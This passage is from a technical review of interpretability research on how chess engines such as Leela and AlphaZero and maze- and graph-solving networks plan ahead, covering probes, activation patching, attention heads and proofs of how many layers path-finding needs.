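score(*y*) = (*U*·*h*(*y*)) · (*V*·*h*(*t*)) + *b*,

where *h* is the activation vector at a square, *U* and *V* are learned matrices that are the same for all squares, and *b* is a learned constant. In the knight puzzle, *t* is g6 and the correct answer is h4. A second probe of the same form then goes from h4 to the rook's starting square, d4. On puzzles that the team had kept out of training, the probe found the third move's landing square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same probe on a network with random weights managed 15%.

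This accuracy applies to hard puzzles that Leela solves and that have a nearly forced best line. According to the post announcing Jenner and colleagues' results, the mechanisms seem to be much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

### Seven moves, and the squares they share

The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% in the original set. Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects in puzzles without this capture. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

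Cruz therefore sorted puzzles by which moves share a landing square, and extended the analysis to longer lines. In Cruz's notation, moves that land on the same square get the same letter. The knight puzzle is AAC because the knight lands on g6, the pawn captures on g6, and the rook lands elsewhere. The importance of the last square depended strongly on the pattern.

| Landing squares | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
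|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures there | Weak |

The same order held when the pattern came later in the line. In five-move puzzles, the fifth move's square mattered most when moves three to five formed AAC, less when they formed ABC, and hardly at all when they formed ACC. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first. When a later part of the line matched the pattern with the strongest effect, it often took precedence over an earlier part. This suggests that the network uses one mechanism at different distances into the future, rather than a separate rule for each distance.

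Cruz tested how far ahead the network looks, using 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines. Probes became less accurate with each further move. For the seventh move, the player's fourth, accuracy was low but still better than on a network with random weights. Seven moves is therefore the furthest look-ahead Cruz could detect in suitable puzzles, not a depth that Leela reaches routinely.

Different heads matter for different types of puzzle. L12H12 matters most for AAC puzzles, especially when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, contributes more to longer lines without checkmate. Puzzles in which all three moves land on one square depend more on two heads in layer 11. In three-move ABC and ACC puzzles, no head had a strong effect when patched. Either the computation for those puzzles is spread across many heads, or the network solves them in some other way.

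The role of the opponent's moves is unclear. Patching the square of an opponent's move (the second or fourth) had no significant direct effect when it differed from the squares of the player's moves, although probes could predict the opponent's moves from the activations. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in their puzzles. They also note that removing the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the player's first move look worse, and the test measures only a drop in that move's odds. The evidence for look-ahead in Leela therefore mostly concerns the player's own moves.

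### More than one line

Representing one good line is look-ahead, but search also requires considering alternatives. Cruz looked for alternative lines in 609 positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in either line often raised the odds of the first move in the other.

Both futures therefore affect the decision, but the result doesn't show that the network compares them directly. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so if patching damages the evidence for B and lowers its score, A's probability rises even if the network scores each move independently.

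Lin and colleagues found evidence that the scoring is largely separate. They replaced each layer of a newer, larger Leela transformer with an approximation that uses only 30 of 16,384 possible features per square. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they found the 100 features whose removal changed the move's probability most. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, compared with 0.17% for random sets. When one move was much more probable than the other, the overlap was only 1.6%. In these positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8%.

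Some of this separation follows from the output stage, which computes each move's score from the move's starting and ending squares. This fits the larger overlap, 14%, when both moves started from the same square. Even so, Leela seems to develop its candidate moves mostly in parallel, whereas in the DRC, the Sokoban agent, two routes suppress each other on the box's square while the plan is still forming. Much of the competition in Leela may happen only when the final formula turns scores into probabilities. This arrangement could count as a simple form of search if each score reflects the move's predicted consequences, but it is ordinary move ranking if the scores come from heuristics.

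### Solutions found and then lost

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues showed this by computing a complete set of move probabilities, called a policy, after every layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the normal output stage. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so this gives 15 policies, plus one for the input.

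The policies played a tournament against one another. The policy read from the input was rated 351. Ratings rose to 993 at layer 5, then changed slowly, reaching 1117 at layer 11. Over the last three layers they climbed to 1356, 1670 and 2268. This late rise begins at about the depth where L12H12 passes on information about the third move. That is consistent with look-ahead playing an important role, but much else changes in those layers too.

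One solved puzzle closely resembles the knight sacrifice on g6, with the colours reversed. Black's knight gives check on g3, White's pawn captures it, and Black's rook checkmates on h6. The table shows the probabilities of three moves after selected layers.

| Move | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3 (correct) | 15.2% | 26.7% | 19.0% | 39.1% | 28.0% | 49.2% | 87.6% |
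| Queen to g1 | 1.3% | 22.7% | 49.0% | 22.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Rook to h6 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 51.7% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

Early layers favour captures, and layer 9 favours a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12, the top move is rook to h6, the mating move played too early. This may be a trace of the future move in the network's activations. But a rook on h6 would also threaten the king's file immediately, so a heuristic could also make it the top move.

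In many other puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them and 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

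Some of these intermediate solutions could be luck, since 15 rankings give the right move many chances to come first. To check this, the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again mattered far more than ordinary squares, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, although probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones. In puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, zeroing that weight dropped that move from first place 29.9% of the time. Look-ahead therefore contributed to at least some of the lost solutions.

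The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used terms such as king safety and threats from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. For each layer, they calculated how much an average move from that layer's policy would change a term:

average change = Σ *p*(*m*) · change(*m*),

where the sum runs over all legal moves *m*. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

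They then steered the network at layer 13 so that it placed less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

The 71.7% figure is good evidence that caution suppresses many correct moves, but steering may not have restored a solution from look-ahead each time. In the set of 10,000 puzzles, steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles usually reward aggressive moves, so a more aggressive network will find some solutions that it had never ranked first. The causal experiments cover only one network, although forgotten puzzles also appear in several other Leela transformers.

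When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target doesn't explain the network's mistakes. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They think it learned to play cautiously, which works in most games, and did the same in these puzzles, where caution fails.

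Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. The choice depended partly on White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing a feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the checkmating move to 90.6%. Their analysis suggests that the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence, though this is one carefully chosen position.

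Training can also correct some puzzles that the network narrowly fails. Miłosz and colleagues found that when the newer network failed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice 71% of the time. They trained it further by having it play against itself without search, with a reward for game results and a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but the training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Training on puzzles alone produced larger tactical gains but lowered the network's rating in games by roughly 260 points. The preference for safe moves may therefore be useful overall, even though it makes the network miss some brilliant ones.

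Forgotten puzzles also complicate comparisons between architectures, because two networks that choose different moves don't necessarily use different planning algorithms. They could use the same look-ahead mechanism, with one favoring cautious moves more strongly in its last layers.

### Look-ahead or learned patterns?

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, not that it searches over several. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but the announcement also describes a simpler possibility, in which the network examines one promising line and falls back on a generally safe move if that line looks bad.

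A chess player who commented on the announcement doubted even the look-ahead claim, and argued that Leela may only have learned multi-move patterns. In the knight puzzle, the network could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would gradually learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can return to h6 and block the check. Such a network would need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its play, and a probe could find the rook's move. But it wouldn't play through the line and assess the result, and it might fail on a combination of pieces it had never seen.

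The critic then tested the network on composed chess problems, which differ from ordinary games and which humans usually solve by calculation. From 193,704 problems, the critic selected 1,895 with exactly one winning move, including 1,274 checkmates in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, although deeper mates should be harder for a network that calculates. Such a network should also predict a win whenever it has found a mate, but Leela's predicted chance of winning averaged around 40% for mates it solved and 30% for those it missed, regardless of depth. When White had far fewer pieces, the prediction fell to nearly zero even if Leela had chosen the winning move.

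The critic concluded that calculation can't account for much of Leela's strength, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute. The look-ahead study's lead author replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move because it looks natural, without representing why it works. To avoid such lucky answers, Jenner and colleagues had discarded puzzles that the weak network could solve. The lead author agreed that look-ahead might explain only a small part of Leela's strength, but thought the critic's puzzles were too unusual to rule out a larger role.

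The depth test is also less decisive than it seems. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, Lin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the newer network, whose accuracy fell from 99.6% for mate in one to 77.6% for mate in four and 70.7% for mate in five. Accuracy would fall this way if the network were looking ahead, but also if it were recognizing patterns, because long combinations are more varied and any particular one is rarer in training. The critic suggested that short mates in composed problems may have especially surprising first moves. Comparing accuracy by depth therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations unless the puzzles are equally familiar and their first moves equally surprising.

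The predicted winning chances are harder to explain away, because a reliable calculation that ended in checkmate should have made the network almost certain of a win. But look-ahead could help the network choose a move without much affecting its predicted chances. The forgotten puzzles show that a solution the network represents need not determine its output. In 97% of them, the network rated the position after the correct move as better than the position after its own choice. To get those ratings, the researchers had to play each move on the board and run the network again. This one step of outside search evidently supplied something that the network had failed to use in a single pass.

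Part of the dispute is about where pattern recognition ends. In the discussion under Jenner and colleagues' post, Jenner described a continuum in which a network might learn the rook mate only for h4, for the whole h-file, for any file, or as part of a general way to trap valuable pieces. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads help it use future moves in many positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 works at several distances into the future supports this view. But L12H12 also responds mainly to particular patterns of captures and checkmates, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

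The critic proposed an experiment to test whether a network follows its own predicted moves to their end or relies on stored patterns. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but remove one tactical pattern from the checkmate examples while keeping it in the move examples. The network should still recognise checkmates with that pattern if it follows its predicted moves, but miss them if it relies on stored patterns. The critic expected it to miss them. The lead author expected it to recognise them if the missing pattern was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as every checkmate along the back row.

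## How architecture shapes path-finding in mazes and graphs

In chess, it is hard to separate look-ahead from learned patterns because nobody can list all the patterns a strong player might recognise. Mazes and small graphs are simpler. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some of them, and a maze is a graph whose nodes are squares. Several textbook algorithms find paths through graphs, and researchers can work out how many layers a network would need to run each one. Comparing these layer counts with what trained networks do gives some idea of how much the architecture influences the algorithm.

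### The cost of a 16-step path

Suppose the start and goal are 16 steps apart, at opposite ends of a straight corridor. A convolutional network with 3×3 filters can extend a path by one square per layer. A path that grows only from the start reaches the goal after 16 layers. If paths grow from both ends, they meet after 8 layers.

Attention can join path segments into longer ones, doubling their length with each layer. At first, each square holds only the location of the next square on the path. In the first layer, all squares at the same time copy the location held by the next square, so each now holds the location two steps ahead. In the second layer, each square copies from the square two steps ahead and gets the location four steps ahead. The third layer extends this to 8 steps and the fourth to 16.

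| Method | Steps covered by *L* layers | Layers for 16 steps | Layers for 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend from one end | *L* | 16 | 64 |
| Extend from both ends | 2*L* | 8 | 32 |
| Join equal segments | 2^*L* | 4 | 6 |

The attention figures assume that each square's activation vector already stores the next square and that attention selects exactly the right one. If the path forks, the vector has to store several next squares, which takes more room.

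The convolutional figures assume plain 3×3 filters and one step of the path per layer. They also overstate the benefit of growing the path from both ends. After 8 layers, only the middle of the corridor has information from both ends. If an agent at the start has to choose between two corridors, information about the goal still needs 16 layers to reach the agent. Global pooling, which the DRC uses to send information across the whole board, reduces this delay for coarse facts, such as whether a route has connected somewhere.

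A 16-step path strictly requires 16 layers only if it is straight, because information in a convolutional network passes through walls. A path that goes up seven squares, across two and down seven also has 16 steps, but it ends two squares from where it began, and the starting square's window covers all of it after seven layers. With enough channels, a network could in principle have the answer by then. Seven layers are also enough to connect any two squares on an 8×8 Sokoban board, and a DRC(3,3) has nine per game step. It therefore probably needs thinking time because its algorithm extends routes square by square, not because its filters reach too short a distance.

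### What a transformer of a given depth can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can decide whether a path connects two nodes by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths it covers. Let *B*ₖ(*i*,*j*) be true if a path of at most 2^*k* steps leads from node *i* to node *j*. Then

*B*ₖ₊₁(*i*,*j*) is true if, for some node *m*, both *B*ₖ(*i*,*m*) and *B*ₖ(*m*,*j*) are true.

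The construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers for a graph with *n* nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 for about 2.1 billion. For the 17 squares of the corridor, it would use 28 layers, more than extending the path step by step would need, because 18 layers are fixed overhead. It also needs *n*³ blank input positions as working space, or about two million for 128 nodes. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for graphs of every size.

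Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found an exact limit for a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its result to the activations instead of adding it. With *L* layers, this network can handle any graph whose connected nodes are at most 3^*L* steps apart. The distance triples at each layer. If each node stores the set of nodes it can reach within *r* steps, it can attend to a node up to 2*r* steps away, because their sets can overlap. Copying that node's set adds another *r* steps. Three layers therefore cover 27 steps, more than enough for the corridor. Ye and colleagues proved that no network of this kind with non-negative weights can handle every graph beyond this limit. They also trained two-layer and three-layer networks without restricting the weights, and these were reliable only up to 9 and 27 steps,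 respectively.

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that a transformer's number of layers must grow at least logarithmically with the size of the graph, assuming an unproved conjecture about parallel computers. The exceptions are networks whose activation vectors grow in proportion to the graph and networks with an enormous number of blank input positions. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) ranks graph tasks by the width a constant-depth transformer needs. Width matters because game boards are small compared to the networks. Some of the maze transformers discussed below have 512 activations per input position for mazes of at most 49 squares, so the lower bound on depth barely constrains them.

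*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares transformers with networks that pass messages only along the edges of a graph. Those networks need far more layers than transformers to decide whether a graph is connected, because their depth must grow polynomially with the size of the graph. Convolutional networks have a similar limitation, but they pass messages between neighbouring squares of a maze whether or not a wall separates them.

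These proofs concern what a network could compute with some choice of weights. A network with enough layers to join path segments may still learn to extend a path one step at a time, or to guess.

### A convolutional network that fills in dead ends

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) describes convolutional networks that learned to mark the path from start to goal in pictures of small mazes. Recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, solved more large mazes than feed-forward networks of the same effective depth. They solved even more when run for longer, and models trained with 20 iterations solved more than 70% of the large mazes when run for 25 iterations.

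*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal and Emam, 2022) improved the design by supplying the original maze again at every iteration. The network trained on 9×9 mazes and solved 201×201 mazes when it ran for more iterations.

This network seems to use an approximate form of dead-end filling, a standard maze algorithm. A square with only one open neighbour can't be on the path unless it is the start or the goal, so the algorithm fills it in. Filling it in may turn the next square into a dead end, which the algorithm then fills in during the next round. If the maze has no loops, only the path is left.

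The rule suits a 3×3 filter because each square needs information only from its neighbours. Unlike the methods in the table, it takes a number of rounds that depends on the side branches and not on the length of the path. A 16-step corridor without side branches needs no rounds. If the longest side branch has five squares, five rounds are enough, because all the branches fill at the same time.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested this explanation in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). The network has only 0.78 million weights, and with 3,000 iterations it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output agreed with dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. Agreement on mazes without loops is weak evidence, because they have only one path and every correct method gives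 the same answer. Mazes with loops are more informative, because dead-end filling can't remove a loop, since none of its squares is a dead end, and the network also left loops in its answers. Running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help.

Another of their tests counts against the explanation that the network learned dead-end filling. In training, the start was always in a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, the share of 9×9 mazes that the network solved fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them all. The network failed on roughly the same share of larger mazes. They conclude that it has only approximately learned dead-end filling. They found no clear evidence of a specific algorithm in the many other networks they trained.

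In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), the network's answer for a pixel last changed after 6.2 iterations on average in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes, across 32 mazes of each size. The side of the maze grew 3.7-fold and the time 3.2-fold. This fits local spreading better than repeated doubling, which would add only a few iterations, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. When each pixel's internal state was frozen as soon as its answer was final, the network solved none of the 9×9 mazes. Freezing should not harm simple dead-end filling. Part of the damage may come from the output layers, which read neighbouring pixels together, but squares with settled answers may also still be passing on information that other squares need.

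### Transformers that join partial paths

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed account of how a transformer uses attention to find paths. The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. Its input is a list of the edges of a 16-node binary tree, followed by a goal at the tip of a branch and the root. It outputs the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

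The network finds the path by working backwards from the goal. Its first layer copies each node's parent to that node's position in the list. Each later layer can then climb one edge by looking up the parent of the node that the previous layer reached, so five later layers can climb five edges. If the path is root, A, B, goal, the second layer retrieves B, the third A and the fourth the root, which shows that A is the next node to output.

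To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal but could differ elsewhere. For paths of up to five edges, the network performed almost as well as before, so the identity of that node is nearly all the information it needs from the head.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the resulting partial paths at input positions whose original content it no longer needs, such as commas. The last layers join these partial paths to the one that leads up from the goal. Patching the stored paths had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, little effect at five, and a substantial effect beyond that. As a fallback, the network raises the probability of any child of the current node that isn't the tip of a branch. All the trees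 had 16 nodes, so the study doesn't show whether the method extends to larger ones. The detailed analysis covers only lists that run from the tips of the tree to the root.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) examines a harder problem, in which a node can have several parents as well as several children. The network reads the edges of a graph with up to 41 nodes and must name the next node on a path from start to goal. It again has six layers with one head each. The researchers traced its computation by altering individual attention weights. They found that each node's position stores a set of nodes that it can reach, or a set of nodes that can reach it. Each layer merges sets that overlap, so a set can double in size. This algorithm explained almost all of the examples they checked in trained networks, and the same method did not find it in an untrained one.

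The network doesn't always merge the largest sets available. Six doublings would cover 64 steps, but the training graphs required at most 20, so it didn't need to use its layers efficiently. This may explain why the solution barely extends to harder problems. A network trained on problems that require searching up to 12 steps ahead also solved those requiring 13 or 14, but none requiring more.

Larger graphs were also harder to learn. In experiments with eight-layer networks, fewer of the 14 random seeds succeeded as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger didn't solve the problem, and neither did letting them write out intermediate steps. Eight layers are enough in principle, since doubling the number of steps covered at each layer would reach 256, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding the right weights by training. These were all small networks trained from scratch, and the researchers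 accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

### Maps of the maze

A network has to represent which squares connect before it can join paths. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as lists of connected squares. In their best network, which had 9.6 million weights, linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze's walls from the activations at a single input position. The probes worked best at the second of 12 layers. During training, their reconstructions improved at about the same time as the network's accuracy. But some other networks solved mazes well without a map that a linear probe could read.

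The best network did much worse on mazes larger than those it trained on. It wrote exactly the right path 82.4% of the time in mazes that filled at most a 6×6 area, the limit in its training, but only 29.3% of the time at 7×7. It still reached the goal in 98.4% of the larger mazes, but mostly by going through walls.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether such maps affect behaviour in two six-layer transformers of about 19 million weights, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Activating the feature for a connection that wasn't in the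 maze could make the transformer plan a path through that connection. Suppressing features to remove existing connections worked less well.

The two transformers differ mainly in how they encode the order of the input. One learns a separate vector for each position, and the other uses rotary encoding, which builds relative position into the attention computation. The rotary network has one feature per connection, while the learned-position network has two, one specific to the connection and one that appears for every connection. Of the networks the team trained, only rotary ones could handle any mazes with more connections than they had seen in training. A small difference in architecture can therefore change how networks represent the same facts and how well their solutions generalize.

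However, dead-end filling, backward chaining and path merging would all need a map of the connections, so these maps can't show which algorithm the networks use.

### Transformers that repeat their layers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a transformer with 27 million weights that repeatedly updates two sets of activations, a high-level state and a low-level state that changes more often. It receives a 30×30 maze grid and marks the path on it. Bansal and Emam's convolutional network performs a very similar task, but HRM can send information across the maze in a single layer.

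Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM forms most of the route in the first of its 16 rounds. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also reports that successful runs nearly always find the solution very early. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) found that, on mazes, activations also change most sharply at the first step. The convolutional network's answers took about 20 iterations to settle on 33×33 mazes. This difference would be expected from attention's longer reach, but the comparison is rough because one round of HRM contains several passes through both of its modules, and HRM was trained on 33×33 mazes while the convolutional network was trained only on 9×9 mazes.

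Rodrigues and Kang also tried to locate the route in HRM's internal states. From the fifth round onwards, replacing the low-level state with one from a different maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. The high-level state mattered mainly in the last round. Using linear probes, they could decode whether a path was valid and whether it connected start and goal, but removing the probes' directions from the activations had no more effect than removing random directions. They describe HRM as repeatedly refining a solution while taking account of the constraints, which is too general for us to tell whether it fills in dead ends, extends a path or joins segments.

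*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reports that HRM is more accurate when it is also given each maze with the start and goal swapped. HRM must therefore sometimes solve only one of the two versions. Ideal dead-end filling treats the start and goal alike, so it would solve both or neither. However, an imperfect version of almost any algorithm could produce the same result.

HRM's hierarchy may not be important. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced its two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, which generalised better across puzzle tasks.

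### Depth-first search, one action at a time

All the networks described so far receive the whole maze or graph. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to explore a hidden tree. At each step it observes only its current node and whether that node is a dead end or the goal. It can move to a child or back to the parent, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal.

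Yang and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with two attention heads can learn depth-first search from this reward alone. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last node with an untried child, and continues from there. One head looks up which children the agent has already tried at the current node. The other detects a failed branch and triggers the return to the parent. Training starts on trees of depth one, where the agent learns to back out of dead ends and avoid repeating itself. It continues on trees of depth two, where the agent learns to leave a node whose children have all failed. The resulting policy also succeeds on deeper trees. If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and later rewards count for less, the agent learns to try those branches first.

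Unlike the results on depth, this is a proof about learning. But it provides little evidence about which algorithm transformers tend to learn, because the environment leaves almost no choice. An episode ends if the agent repeats an action at a node, so the agent can never return to a branch it left unfinished. Only depth-first strategies are certain to find the goal under this rule.

The search also happens through the agent's actions, not inside a forward pass. At each step, the network uses its history to pick one move, without representing a future sequence of moves. This is not planning by the definition used for the Sokoban and chess networks, although an observer would see a systematic search. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) likewise trained a small transformer on the individual steps of depth-first search, and it could then run the search in loop-free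 mazes of varying sizes. An external stack held the branches still to explore, so the network had to compute only one step at a time.

### Separating architecture from task and training

In these studies, convolutional networks fill in dead ends, while transformers chain backward or merge paths. But the studies differ in much more than architecture, so architecture may not explain the different methods.

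| Study | Input | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and Emam | Picture of the maze | Marking the whole path |
| Rodrigues and Kang (HRM) | Grid of squares | Marking the whole path |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | List of edges | Predicting the next node on the path |
| *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | List of edges | Predicting the next node on the path |
| Spies and colleagues | List of connections | Predicting the next square on the path |
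| Yang and colleagues | The agent's own history | Reaching the goal |

The task explains several of the differences. In a tree, each node has only one parent, so climbing from the goal never requires a choice, while descending from the root can require one at every fork. This makes backward chaining the easier method for any architecture. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write out their steps. These models also find the path from goal to root first, then reverse it. Dead-end filling suits a network that has to mark every square of a loop-free maze, because the squares left after excluding the dead ends form the path.

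Training text can even specify which algorithm a network should learn. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a transformer trained on the same 8×8 mazes with solutions written out in five ways, including breadth-first search from both ends, depth-first search and dead-end filling. The training loss covers every written step, so the network has to imitate the algorithm used in the text.

Ye and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence on the effect of training data. They trained a two-layer transformer on random 20-node graphs, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though connected nodes in those graphs are at most nine steps apart, a distance two layers can handle. Their analysis of a simplified transformer suggests that training graphs with distances too long for the network led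 it to rely on a heuristic that treats two nodes with many edges as probably connected. When the team removed those graphs from the training data, the same architecture learned a method that also worked on the chains.

This doesn't explain the difficulties in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, where the network had enough layers to solve every training problem. Even when good training data is necessary, it may not be sufficient.

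Architecture probably most clearly affects whether a network can join distant segments. Both Brinkmann's transformer and the one trained on larger graphs store partial paths in separate places and merge them, which attention makes easy. The Sokoban agent's extension kernels connect two routes only once they have grown until they touch. Leela's head L12H12 also links distant squares directly, but this isn't evidence that it joins partial lines of play.

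Recurrence seems to matter at least as much as the choice between convolution and attention. Recurrent convolutional networks generalized to larger mazes better than feed-forward ones. On Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang found that transformers that repeat their layers outperformed a one-pass transformer that had a broadly similar number of weights and was trained on the same data. A network that reuses one rule can apply it more times on a harder problem, whether or not the rule is local.

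## Comparing convolutional and transformer agents in the same game

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train convolutional networks and transformers on the same data from the same game, then compare the planning circuits of networks that play equally well. No published study seems to have done this at even one network size, let alone across several sizes and training checkpoints. Existing comparisons mostly measure playing strength. *AlphaViT* (2024), for example, compares transformer agents with the convolutional AlphaZero and finds the transformers slightly weaker, but this result doesn't show how either kind of network chooses its moves.

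Chess comes closest to a natural experiment. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, used a convolutional network. Leela began as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, also with a convolutional network, and later switched to transformers.

### What AlphaZero's network learned, and when

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on AlphaZero's 20 residual blocks at many checkpoints over a million training steps. They tested about 200 concepts, including material balance, forks and the overall score from the engine Stockfish 8. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the raw board and on random targets.

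Many concepts became much easier to decode from around 32,000 training steps, when the network's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Material began to predict the network's evaluation of a position at about 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility began to do so at 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between checkpoints and described a similar order before he saw these results.

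Concepts developed very consistently in a second training run, but different runs could prefer different moves. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave at least 85% to another. This is another reason not to infer different algorithms from different moves.

The best evidence of look-ahead came from a probe for whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The probe's accuracy rose throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Leela's transformer, because McGrath and colleagues didn't edit the activations to see whether the network uses this information, and a heuristic could recognise a mating threat from the present position.

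Researchers also found activations that mark where pieces can move diagonally. In the first layer, these activations covered moves of at most three squares, and longer moves appeared only in later layers. This growth resembles that of the routes in Sokoban, but the activations represent possible moves rather than a plan.

### Leela's change of architecture

Convolutional networks pass information across the board slowly, which Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) gives as the reason the older networks failed to recognise ideas that involve distant squares. According to Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023), the switch to transformers began at the output, where a new way of scoring moves with attention made it possible to replace the whole network.

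The project compared its strongest convolutional network, T78, with four transformers. Each network chose its moves in one pass, without search.

| Network | Date | Weights | Operations per position | Elo compared with T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 (convolutional) | December 2021 | 194.5 million | 12.5 billion | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 million | 5.6 billion | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 million | 4.0 billion | +123 |
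| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 million | 4.2 billion | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 million | 7.6 billion | +270 |

An Elo lead of 13 points corresponds to an expected score of about 52%, and a lead of 270 points to about 83%. BT1 is therefore almost exactly as strong as T78 but has half as many weights, while BT4 is about the same size as T78 and much stronger. If a difference in planning appeared in both comparisons, neither size nor strength alone could explain it.

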